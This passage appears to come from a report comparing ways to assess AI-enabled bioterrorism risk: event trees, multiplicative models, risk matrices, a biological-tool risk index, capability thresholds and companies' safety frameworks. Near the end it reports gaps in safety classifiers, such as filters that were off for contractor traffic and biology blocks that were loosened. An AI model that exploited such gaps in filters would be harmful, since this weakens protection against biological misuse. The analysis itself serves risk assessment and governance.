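| | Intruder picks a door at random | Intruder picks the weaker door |
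|---|---|---|
| No new locks | 20% | 20% |
| Very good lock on door A | 11% | 20% |
| Fairly good locks on both | 12% | 12% |

An analyst who assumes that an intruder picks a door at random will recommend locking just one, which won't stop an intruder who checks the doors first. Refusals in one company's chatbot have the same weakness if an equally capable model without them is available elsewhere.

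*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to that target and that weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This criticism is only partly fair, because any single scenario among thousands should have a small probability, and the total can still be large once the analyst adds them up. The argument about the doors, that fixed probabilities do not change when the defence changes, is stronger.

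The committee also made criticisms that apply to any large model. DHS published only relative scores, without the constant needed to convert them back to absolute values, so readers could not tell whether a top-ranked agent threatened ten lives or ten million. DHS asked experts for probability distributions over probabilities, when single values would have given the same answer. The disease models also needed data that did not exist.

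In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, the committee describes several remedies. The simplest keeps the event tree but turns each terrorist decision into a choice of whichever branch does the most expected damage. A second adds the defender's decisions before and after the attack:

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigated(d, a, m)]

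The defender picks investments, the attacker sees them and picks the most harmful attack, and the defender then uses the available resources to limit the damage. The third remedy is a game-theory model in which the consequences vary at random. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers. It is relatively cheap and reveals what planners have overlooked, but does not show how to divide a budget between defences.

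DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It replied that its experts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the proposed models assume an attacker always knows which early choices will lead to the worst outcome, which the US government could not always predict even with sophisticated models. Analysts would also need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) later defended event trees in more detail in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Both sides had a stake in the debate. Ezell had already reviewed the literature for DHS, and Parnell, who chaired the committee, had been presenting one of the proposed remedies at conferences.

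DHS was right that a perfect attacker is unrealistic, but expert judgement does not solve the problem of an intruder who checks the locks before choosing a door. Experts who considered terrorists' aims in 2006 were judging the defences of that year, so DHS would have to ask them again before using their numbers to evaluate new defences. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua apply to terrorism, is a middle way in which the analyst models the attacker's decision but stays uncertain about what the attacker wants and knows. If there is an 80% chance that the intruder checks the locks first, the single good lock leaves a risk of about 18%, still well above the 12% from two fairly good ones.

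DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it considered "credible, substantiated and actionable", but it kept using event trees. According to The Regulatory Review, the decision analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt, one of Ezell's co-authors, later described probabilistic risk analysis as the department's predominant approach to terrorism. The department's best argument relied on terrorists being poor at predicting consequences, and it may weaken if capable AI advisers make some of them better at it.

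### Ranges and rare catastrophes

A later model, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), comes closer to what a policymaker wants to know because it estimates the yearly risk that an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It multiplies six factors: how many people have the means, what share could do the laboratory work, what share would also overcome the practical obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attempt is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

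Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. The yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Unlike Walsh's scores, the estimate starts from a result that a trial could measure directly, the number of people who complete the work. But the estimate also depends on motive. Righetti assumes that people without doctorates in laboratory biology would try twice as often with this help, which no test of a model's capabilities can confirm.

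Much of the uncertainty in the two probability ranges, such as how often anyone wants to do this, affects both figures in the same direction and largely cancels out when the analyst divides one by the other. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI could make no difference. It is better to calculate the ratio within each simulated run and report its range alongside the two totals.

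An estimate that multiplies a long chain of factors should usually have a wide range. If each of five factors could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are unrelated, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five errors go the same way, for example because the same optimistic experts supplied every number, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243.

The choice of average also matters. Righetti's 2,000 deaths is a median, the middle of the simulated results. If five equally plausible estimates were 100, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 35,000 deaths a year, the median would be 2,000 but the mean would be 9,120, because the highest estimate exceeds the other four combined. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save needs the mean, and should also know how much of it comes from the most pessimistic estimate.

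Rare catastrophes make estimates of expected deaths unstable. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) draws on studies of past chemical and biological terrorism in which each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack about three times less likely. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about three times as much to the expected total as the one before. If this pattern holds, raising the largest outcome the analyst considers from 100,000 deaths to 10 million makes the expected total about ten times larger, even with no new evidence about attacks. The paper rightly calls its own extrapolation naive, since the record of small attacks contains little information about whether the pattern holds for enormous ones.

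A single fixed figure for consequence hides the range of possible outcomes. Walsh's 100,000 deaths could be an average that includes a small chance of almost a million, and Kaplan and Garrick's curve would show that chance. If a full curve is too much for a short briefing, the analyst can give the chances of at least 1,000, at least 100,000 and at least 10 million deaths.

The 2006 DHS report had a sensible format for showing risk estimates and their uncertainty. According to the National Academies, it gave each agent a vertical line on a logarithmic scale, with a dot for the mean and a tick for the 95th percentile. However, the report used normalised units. Real units would have let readers see both how large each risk was and how uncertain the estimate was.

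### How risk chains meet the criteria

| Criterion | Walsh's calculation | Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | Missing, since each scenario has one actor | Covered by counts of people in three groups |
| Needed skill | Inferred from written answers | Covered by laboratory success rates |
| Vulnerability | Only through the odds at each step | Partly, through practical obstacles |
| Governability | No separate measure | No separate measure |
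| Magnitude of consequences | One notional figure | A range of deaths |
| Existing countermeasures | Only through the odds at each step | Partly, through the chance of being stopped |
| Accidents and misuse | Misuse only | Misuse only |
| Interaction | Steps treated as independent | Help with laboratory work and planning combined |
| Stated baseline | The internet without a chatbot | Estimated risk without the new AI abilities |
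| Revision | No review date | An online version with adjustable inputs |
| Stated uncertainty | Spread of simulated results, assumptions discussed | 90% ranges and outside reviewers |
| Benefits | Recommended for comparison, not estimated | Outside the model |
| Link to decisions | None | Result compared with published levels of harm |
| Comparable results | Clear formula, disputable inputs | Clear formula, similar medians from reviewers |

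Step-by-step estimates are strongest on baselines, because the analyst has to state the odds without AI before claiming that AI changes them. They are weak on governability, because two models that give the same help get the same figure, even if one is downloadable and the other can be withdrawn by its company.

Step-by-step estimates can be compared even when the numbers are disputed, because two assessors with different totals can trace the gap to particular steps. Righetti asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, for their own estimates. Their median estimates of the rise in yearly probability were 0.1% to 0.6%, not far from his. But they were reviewing his report, so his figures may have influenced theirs. A panel that had not seen the report would be a better check.

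Neither model covers accidents, although a chain may suit them better than it suits attacks. An accident chain might multiply the number of experiments in a year by the chance of a spill, the chance that containment fails and the chance that nobody notices in time. The steps can still depend on each other, since a badly run laboratory is likely to be careless at every step. But accidents do not adapt to new safeguards as attackers can, and laboratories could collect records of spills and near misses, which would give analysts data for their estimates.

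## Risk matrices, scores and indices

A laboratory with no records of spills cannot assign numbers to the steps in an accident chain, but its safety officer still has to decide which hazards to deal with first. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) mentions uses in road building, finance and counter-terrorism, and the World Health Organization has adopted the method for acute public health events.

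Whoever designs the matrix gives each cell a risk level in advance. Assessors then choose a row and a column for each hazard and read off the level. A simple matrix might look like this:

| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |

For an additive score, the assessor rates several factors, usually from 1 to 5, adds up the ratings and looks up the total in a list of bands, such as 7 to 9 for "medium".

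Both methods use ordinal scales, which give an order but not the distances between ranks. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, for example, because the winner is first whether they finish one second or one minute ahead of the runner-up.

### De Haro's procedure

De Haro (2024), in *Biosecurity Risk Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Synthetic Biology*, offers a procedure for biorisk managers, who look after safety and security in laboratories. It has seven steps:

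1. Describe the AI application and the planned experiments.
2. Look up the application in a table of 13 uses, each with a starting risk level. Vaccine development starts at low, protein design at moderate and gene editing at high.
3. Check the AI system for five vulnerabilities: weak data privacy, poor or biased data, opaque reasoning, unreliable predictions, and theft of data or intellectual property.
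4. Rate the system's maturity on six levels, from "emerging" to "obsolete", and its automation on seven, from none to full autonomy.
5. Judge the possible consequences, place them on a matrix, and assign one of four risk levels, from low to very high.
6. Choose measures to reduce the risk.
7. Monitor the system and repeat the assessment when something changes.

Starting from a particular experiment is sensible because the same chatbot may be harmless in one project and worrying in another. De Haro set the starting levels in consultation with experts and expects users to adapt them. Some of these levels are inconsistent with the definitions. For example, designing new genes from scratch starts at "very high", with a note that it is difficult to achieve, even though "very high" means that both probability and impact are extremely high.

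A more serious problem is that the maturity scale can get the risk of misuse backwards. It gives emerging and obsolete systems a high risk rating and the most advanced systems a low one, because De Haro expects advanced systems to be reliable and to have good safeguards. This makes sense for accidents, since a system that makes fewer mistakes should cause fewer accidents. But a reliable system is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. An assessor could avoid the problem by rating maturity twice, once for accidents and once for misuse.

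De Haro demonstrated the procedure on ChatGPT 4.0, with these results:

| Item | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot can do in synthetic biology | Low |
| Data privacy | Unable to assess |
| Data quality and bias | Unable to assess |
| Transparency | Moderate |
| Reliability | Unable to assess |
| Theft of data | Low |
| Maturity ("strategic") | Moderate |
| Automation ("partial") | Moderate |
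| Ability to operate biological design tools | Low |
| **Overall** | **Low** |

Three ratings are low, three are moderate and three are missing, but the overall result is low. The example gives no reason for this result. A more cautious assessor could have concluded "moderate, with important gaps" from the same entries. The missing ratings matter most because they include reliability, and bad laboratory advice can cause accidents.

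Part of the evidence was also weak. When De Haro pressed the chatbot on dual-use topics, it refused and described its ethical guidelines. Its refusal to one careful questioner is some evidence of a safeguard, but its description of its own rules adds none. The low rating for design tools depended on the chatbot's inability to operate them, a limit that no longer applies to language models in general. Under the seventh step, an assessor would have to redo the example before citing it today.

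### Adding up a threat

Syafitri and Mantoro borrowed their scoring method from a textbook on intelligence analysis by Hank Prunckun. Assessors rate each element from 1 (negligible) to 5 (acute) and calculate two totals:

Threat = (desire + expectation) + (knowledge + resources)

Vulnerability = attractiveness + ease of attack + impact

Desire is how eagerly someone pursues a harmful goal, and expectation is how confident they are of achieving it. Assessors then rate likelihood from A (almost certain) to E (rare) and consequence from 1 to 5, and use a matrix to find the final risk level.

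| | Language models | Biological AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | 4 | 5 |
| Expectation | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Resources | 3 | 4 |
| **Threat** | **15** | **17** |
| Attractiveness | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of attack | 3 | 2 |
| Impact | 3 | 5 |
| **Vulnerability** | **10** | **10** |
| Likelihood and consequence | B4 (likely, major) | C5 (possible, catastrophic) |
| **Final level** | **Extreme** | **Extreme** |

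Syafitri and Mantoro chose these scores by judgement after a literature review, without measuring anything, so the scores are useful for illustrating the arithmetic but are not findings about risk.

Some of the faults are in the bands and would be easy to correct. A threat score of 13 to 15 counts as "high" and one of 15 to 20 as "extreme", so 15 belongs to both. Syafitri and Mantoro call the language models' 15 "high". They call the biological tools' 17 "acute", but that band covers only 10 to 12, and 17 is in the "extreme" band. No threat can fall in the lowest band, 1 to 3, because the score is the sum of four ratings that are each at least 1.

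The addition itself is harder to fix. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and lets a high rating on one element make up for a low one on another. A well-funded vaccine laboratory whose staff have no wish to hurt anyone rates 1 for desire and 5 for everything else, a total of 16, so the method classes it as an extreme threat. But without desire there is no deliberate threat, however good the equipment. Of the 625 possible combinations of four ratings, 52 add up to 15, so that one total covers very different people.

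The totals also look more precise than the ratings behind them. If each rating could be off by one point, the language models' threat score could be anywhere from 11 to 19 and the biological tools' from 13 to 20. The two-point gap between them is therefore very weak evidence that the biological tools pose the greater threat.

It is also unclear whom the ratings describe. Syafitri and Mantoro list the AI tools as the "threat agents", but software has no desires, so the assessor has to imagine a user. They imagined cybercriminals for language models and terrorist groups for biological tools, which may explain the different desire ratings, but terrorists can use language models too. They also mention careless researchers under desire, although such researchers do not want an accident. For resources, they justify the biological tools' higher rating by noting that harmful design work requires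 a laboratory, equipment and sometimes funding. If the rating is meant to show what resources an attacker has, these requirements should reduce the threat.

The equal vulnerability scores hide the fact that language models are easier to exploit while biological tools could do more damage, which a policymaker would want to know. The final matrix reflects this difference in the codes B4 and C5 but labels both "extreme". Syafitri and Mantoro give no rule for converting the threat and vulnerability totals into those codes, so another assessor could agree with all seven ratings and still choose a different cell.

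### Cox's criticism and the case for matrices

Many of these problems are common to all methods of this kind. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. If "unlikely" means anything below 1% a year, a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.9% falls in the same cell as one that is a thousand times less likely, at 0.0009%.

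A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is rated high risk if both are high, low risk if neither is, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose also that more frequent hazards are milder, with frequency = 0.75 − severity for every hazard.

| | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Matrix level |
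|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Hazard B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

Hazard B is more than twice as large a risk as hazard A but gets the lower rating. In this example, every hazard in a medium cell is a smaller risk than every hazard in the low cell. Using the matrix to choose the larger risk from such a pair would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time. This is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Biological hazards probably often follow that pattern, with many small mishaps and very few disasters.

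Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether the problem arises in practice. They placed 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada on a matrix, using real frequency estimates. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. Range compression was obvious, since the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix misordered risks only after they added hypothetical infections, generated from a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. However, no real infection reached the high categories, so the test provides little evidence about catastrophic risks, which matter most in biosecurity.

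*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) defends the method from a practitioner's point of view. Talbot has some interest in the outcome, having helped create software that includes a matrix builder. Talbot accepts Cox's points but argues that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own. In a workshop, a matrix gives people something specific to discuss, and the discussion can be worth more than the rating. A risk among the ten worst needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth.

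Talbot agrees that a matrix should not determine spending. In one example, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen is a low risk, but a plumber costs so little that the repair is probably worthwhile.

The most useful part of the defence is Talbot's advice that a risk statement name the consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the danger and the event. "Terrorism" is too broad to rate, and so is "misuse of language models in genetic engineering", which Syafitri and Mantoro tried to place. "A student follows a chatbot's wrong advice about sterilising equipment and contaminates the department's yeast collection" is specific enough for two assessors to discuss the same risk. Talbot expects independent teams to produce similar rankings when statements and definitions are precise, but offers no trial that shows this.

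Talbot's essay adds the two ranks in each cell, and is less convincing when it states that multiplying them would give the same priorities. Ranks of 1 and 5 have a larger sum than ranks of 2 and 3 (6 against 5) but a smaller product (5 against 6), so the order reverses. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* describes multiplying as the traditional method, but multiplying has no better justification than adding if the ranks only give an order.

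Adding the ranks makes sense in one case, when each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase. Moving one step up in likelihood and one step down in severity then leaves the expected harm about the same and the sum of the ranks unchanged. A biosafety officer with records of spills could define likelihood in this way, but nobody could do the same for desire.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks with value ranges and probability distributions. These are better where data exist, but in this field the ranges may be too wide to support many conclusions. A matrix is still a reasonable way to sort a long list of risks quickly, if assessors define the categories, report the cell as well as the colour, and do not treat two risks with the same label as equal.

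### An index of biological AI tools

The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2025) applies scoring on a much larger scale. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to help developers, funders and policymakers decide which tools to examine more closely. The index covers specialised tools but not general chatbots.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131 from 76 countries. Of these, 367 had potential frontier capabilities, meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. The team then picked 57 for detailed assessment, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs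 and capabilities relevant to misuse.

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools assesses 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, and combines the results into a composite score with three bands.

| Band | Meaning | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High priority for reducing risk | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Review case by case | 15 | 26% |
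| Remainder | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Rating both availability and capability is clearly better than rating capability alone. Many of these tools need only modest computing power and public data, and nobody can recall a tool once its developer has released it openly.

However, a composite score can hide the reason for a rating. If an assessor rates capability and availability from 1 to 5 and adds the ratings, a powerful prototype that only its laboratory can use scores 6 (5 + 1), and so does a weak program on general release (1 + 5). The prototype needs a decision before its release, but the weak program may need no action. Readers can tell such cases apart only if they see the separate ratings.

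The 23% is the share of red tools among 57 advanced tools that the team selected for variety, so it does not describe biological AI tools in general. The 13 red tools make up about 1% of all 1,131 tools, but that is not the true share either, because the team did not score the other 1,074. A later edition that selected different tools could report a higher percentage even if no tool had become more dangerous.

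BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of that name, reports that 61.5% of high-risk tools (8 of 13) are fully open source. This is worrying, since anyone can copy those eight. But it does not show that developers are especially likely to make their most dangerous tools open source. Availability counts towards the composite, so an open tool is more likely to fall in the red band than an equally capable closed one. To find out whether capability and openness are correlated, an analyst would have to compare the share of open tools at each capability level before combining the ratings.

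Outsiders cannot repeat the scoring, because the index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this omission as a deliberate precaution. It seems wise, since a ranked list could help malicious users choose a tool, but it also makes follow-up research harder. To compare American and British rules for protein-engineering tools, the category with the most red ratings, the team had to build a substitute list from a public database. They found 42 American and 11 British models but acknowledge that the database left out some influential ones. As a compromise, independent assessors could score the real list in confidence and publish only how often they agreed with the original ratings.

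The index assesses tools one at a time, so it can miss risks that arise from combining them. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose model or an AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) counts components of increasingly automated workflows among biological tools, so such connections are becoming part of ordinary research. Matrices have the same limit. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in an international risk assessment standard that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. With either method, assessors therefore have to rate likely combinations as separate items.

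Most of the 57 tools had appeared within the previous 18 months, so the ratings will soon be out of date. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that would be updated continuously. It would search automatically for new tools and use a language model to help screen their technical descriptions before experts reviewed them. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get the details.

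RAND also plans a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, and specifies that the result will not be a safety certificate. That caution is necessary because developers who can see how each answer changes the score may be tempted to adjust their answers. For example, changing "open release" to "access on request" would reduce the risk only if someone checked the requests.

### How the scoring methods meet the criteria

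| Criterion | De Haro's procedure | Syafitri and Mantoro's scores | Global Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | No separate measure | Partly, through ease of attack | Covered by availability |
| Needed skill | Noted for some applications | Partly, through knowledge and ease of attack | Partly, through accessibility |
| Vulnerability | Five weaknesses of the AI system | A score from three elements | No separate measure |
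| Governability | Partly, through oversight and automation | Discussed, not scored | Partly, through availability |
| Magnitude of consequences | One side of the matrix | Rated twice, as impact and as consequence | Partly, through capabilities |
| Existing countermeasures | Considered in the example | Mentioned under ease of attack | No separate measure |
| Accidents and misuse | Both | Both, mixed in one score | Misuse |
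| Interaction | Asks about links to design tools | Tools scored separately | Tools scored separately |
| Stated baseline | No separate measure | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| Revision | Regular monitoring | No review date | Continuous updates planned |
| Stated uncertainty | Gaps noted, then lost in the overall rating | None | Not shown by the colours |
| Benefits | Weighed in the conclusion | Mentioned, not scored | Left to future assessments |
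| Link to decisions | A step for choosing safeguards | Ranks risks for treatment | A recommended response for each colour |
| Comparable results | Shared tables, unclear final step | Repeatable sums, subjective ratings | One method for 57 tools, names withheld |

None of the three has a separate measure for the baseline. As with the 2018 framework, assessors could add a question about it, so that a tool does not rank highly for something older software already did.

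Countermeasures would be harder to add to the index in a useful way. According to BISI, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards, so for now nearly all would get the same rating.

The index has the clearest link to decisions, because each colour comes with a suggested response and a funder can act on a list of 13 tools much more easily than on a list of 1,131. But a developer is free to ignore a red rating. A capability threshold is meant to prevent this by fixing the response before anyone knows which model will reach it.

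## Capability thresholds and the responses tied to them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which specified safeguards or policy responses are required. Whoever sets one has to decide which dangerous capability it covers, what level is too high, what evidence would show that a model has reached that level, and what response will follow.

A hypothetical company might worry that its chatbot could guide beginners through difficult laboratory work. It decides that the chatbot reaches the threshold if beginners using it complete a harmless procedure at least twice as often as beginners using a search engine. Before release, an outside laboratory will test this in a trial with 200 volunteers. If the chatbot reaches the threshold, the company will release it only with filters that stop at least 95% of a set of hazardous test requests. If the company didn't specify the trial,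 it could argue about whether the chatbot had reached the threshold. It could also install a weak filter and still claim to have kept its promise if it didn't commit to the 95% figure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls these two measurements the "key risk indicator" and the "key control indicator". When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to meet its own threshold. If the company can't do this, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

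### Which capabilities to put first

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue that evaluators should look for capabilities rather than how a model handles particular pathogens. They agree that a list of pathogens is still useful for controlling access to whole organisms, but warn that people who have checked the list may stop looking for other dangers.

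To build their own list, they took the kinds of experiment that a 2024 US policy singled out for review and described the AI ability corresponding to each. For example, an experiment that makes a pathogen spread more easily corresponds to a model that can design such a change. They considered only one AI ability on the list fully realised and scientifically validated at the time.

Pannu and colleagues would test first for abilities that could help to cause a pandemic, or a similar event among animals, plants or the wider environment, because testing every model for every possible accident or misuse would take too much effort. A transmissible pathogen can also keep spreading, and the measures needed to contain it do further damage, whereas harm from a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen is self-limiting. The researchers acknowledge that this priority reverses usual biosafety practice, which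 focuses mostly on common, less serious accidents.

Giving priority to pandemic-scale harms seems right for national governments. A laboratory's safety officer would need different priorities, because a leak that makes one technician ill every few months would never reach a pandemic threshold. The argument for putting pandemics first also depends more on the size of the harm than on how much AI contributes to it. If Montague is right that the worst scenarios include a late step that AI does not make easier, evaluators could spend most of their effort where AI matters least. Pannu and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending that evaluators eventually assess every capability on the list.

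They also want developers to disclose the required safeguards before training and testing a relevant model. The options include leaving hazardous data out of the training set, removing dangerous knowledge after training, restricting access to certain users, and sending the model to the government for a risk–benefit assessment. Developers can leave out hazardous data only before training, which is a practical reason to set the response early.

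### If–then rules for biological AI tools

Large AI companies have written thresholds for their own general-purpose models. Many biological AI tools instead come from university groups, where norms and incentives favour releasing the code and the model openly, according to Pannu and colleagues. In December 2026, RAND published a strategy for these tools. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in the technology, and judged existing governance unable to respond to new hazardous capabilities in near real time.

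The proposed remedy is an "if–then" strategy, which identifies hazardous capabilities that tools might acquire, sets a risk threshold for each, and links each threshold to policy responses. Some of these responses are preparations that policymakers can make before any tool reaches the threshold.

A hypothetical if-then rule might cover tools that predict how changing a microbe's genes will alter its behaviour. If a tool's predictions for a harmless microbe proved correct in the laboratory at least 80% of the time, the rule could require the developer to offer it only as a hosted service for verified researchers and not publish its files. A government could prepare by paying for the laboratory test and setting up the hosting service in advance. A small university group could probably afford neither, and without them it would have to choose between publishing the tool and abandoning it.

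The timing is difficult because nobody can recall a tool after an open release. In 2025, the National Academies committee on AI in the life sciences recommended that US agencies act earlier, by starting to watch for a capability when someone collects the kind of dataset that could support it. Biological tools need large amounts of good data, and Pannu and colleagues describe a shortage of data on what biological sequences do as a barrier to better models. A new dataset may therefore give months of notice, but it would give none if a company collected the data privately or if a new method needed much less of it.

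A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ computing operations. Developers know this figure before training starts, so it is hard to dispute, but it is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Models for genomes and proteins had already passed the threshold when the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

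Specialists seem to favor rules that tie concrete triggers to predefined responses. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop whose participants strongly supported modular rules of this kind and wanted specific, measurable indicators to replace broad hypothetical scenarios. With modular rules, a government can revise one without reopening the others, which is useful when one type of tool improves faster than the rest.

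### The companies' biological thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies committed to publishing thresholds for intolerable risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that three of them use for biology. The table paraphrases their wording. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm together.

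| Company and version | Lower threshold | Does the company treat it as reached? | Upper threshold | Does the company treat it as reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Significant help with known types of weapon for people with basic technical training | Yes, since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | Significant help for expert-backed teams towards harm far beyond past catastrophes | No, for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
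| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes, for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering work without people | No, for GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No, for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 | None published | Not applicable |

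These documents change often. Anthropic lists version 3.4 as the newest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework that same month, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

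OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, so it counts the whole increase since then, even if each new model adds only a little. But almost any good chatbot may now exceed the threshold, in which case the threshold no longer distinguishes between this year's models.

Google DeepMind's threshold differs because it refers to harm as well as ability. A model could meet OpenAI's definition by giving novices meaningful help, but not add harm "at severe scale" if few people would misuse it or other obstacles would stop them. The "yes" for OpenAI and the "no" for Google DeepMind therefore do not show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than GPT-5.

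### When a threshold counts as reached

Companies often treat a threshold as reached without having shown that it has been. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its lower threshold but applied the safeguards as a precaution, and Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 was also provisional. A company's response can depend on whether it requires proof that a model is over the threshold or proof that it is under it. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of beginners' success, and a small trial puts the effect at 1.8 times, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.7. The range includes values on both sides of 2, so a company that waits for proof of danger will do nothing, while one that wants proof of safety will act.

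The precautionary rule suits biology, where trials are small and a mistake could cause severe harm. But if a company treats every uncertain result as a crossed threshold, its safeguards will depend more on how good its tests are than on how dangerous its models are.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to write a threshold that still makes sense once models get close to it. In April 2026 the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even its lower threshold. It added that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help if the upper threshold was read literally. Anthropic did not adopt that reading because it thought the wording did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. It expected to revise the text.

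This may well have been the right decision, since strict safeguards against help that hardly changes the danger would burden researchers for little benefit. But it weakens the main argument for thresholds, which is that outsiders can predict what a company will do. If the company can decide after testing that its words meant something narrower, readers of the policy cannot know which results will lead to action. The policy then in force also did not name the tests that would settle the question. According to Anterola and colleagues, it called instead for "a compelling argument" that the model did not significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

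OpenAI has since provided a clearer case in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, states that Astra is the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework after Astra came close to that threshold, which could have looked like moving the threshold, but the company announced that Astra had crossed it.

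### Whether the response works

For biology, a common response is to add classifiers, programs that check conversations and block hazardous ones. A company can appear to meet this commitment by filtering its public product while leaving other routes to the model unfiltered. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that these classifiers were missing from 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded one of its own earlier verdicts. The figure is not evidence that contractors tried to cause harm, but it shows why a threshold rule should list every route by which people can reach the model.

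Classifiers also block legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of that cut doesn't show how much protection was lost. If a filter blocks 10,000 requests a day and only 50 are dangerous, removing 8,500 blocks could let through none of the dangerous requests or most of them. To measure the loss, an assessor would need to know how many hazardous test requests the filter caught before and after the change.

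### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

In December 2025 the safety organisation SaferAI published the most detailed outside review of such policies. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

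| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

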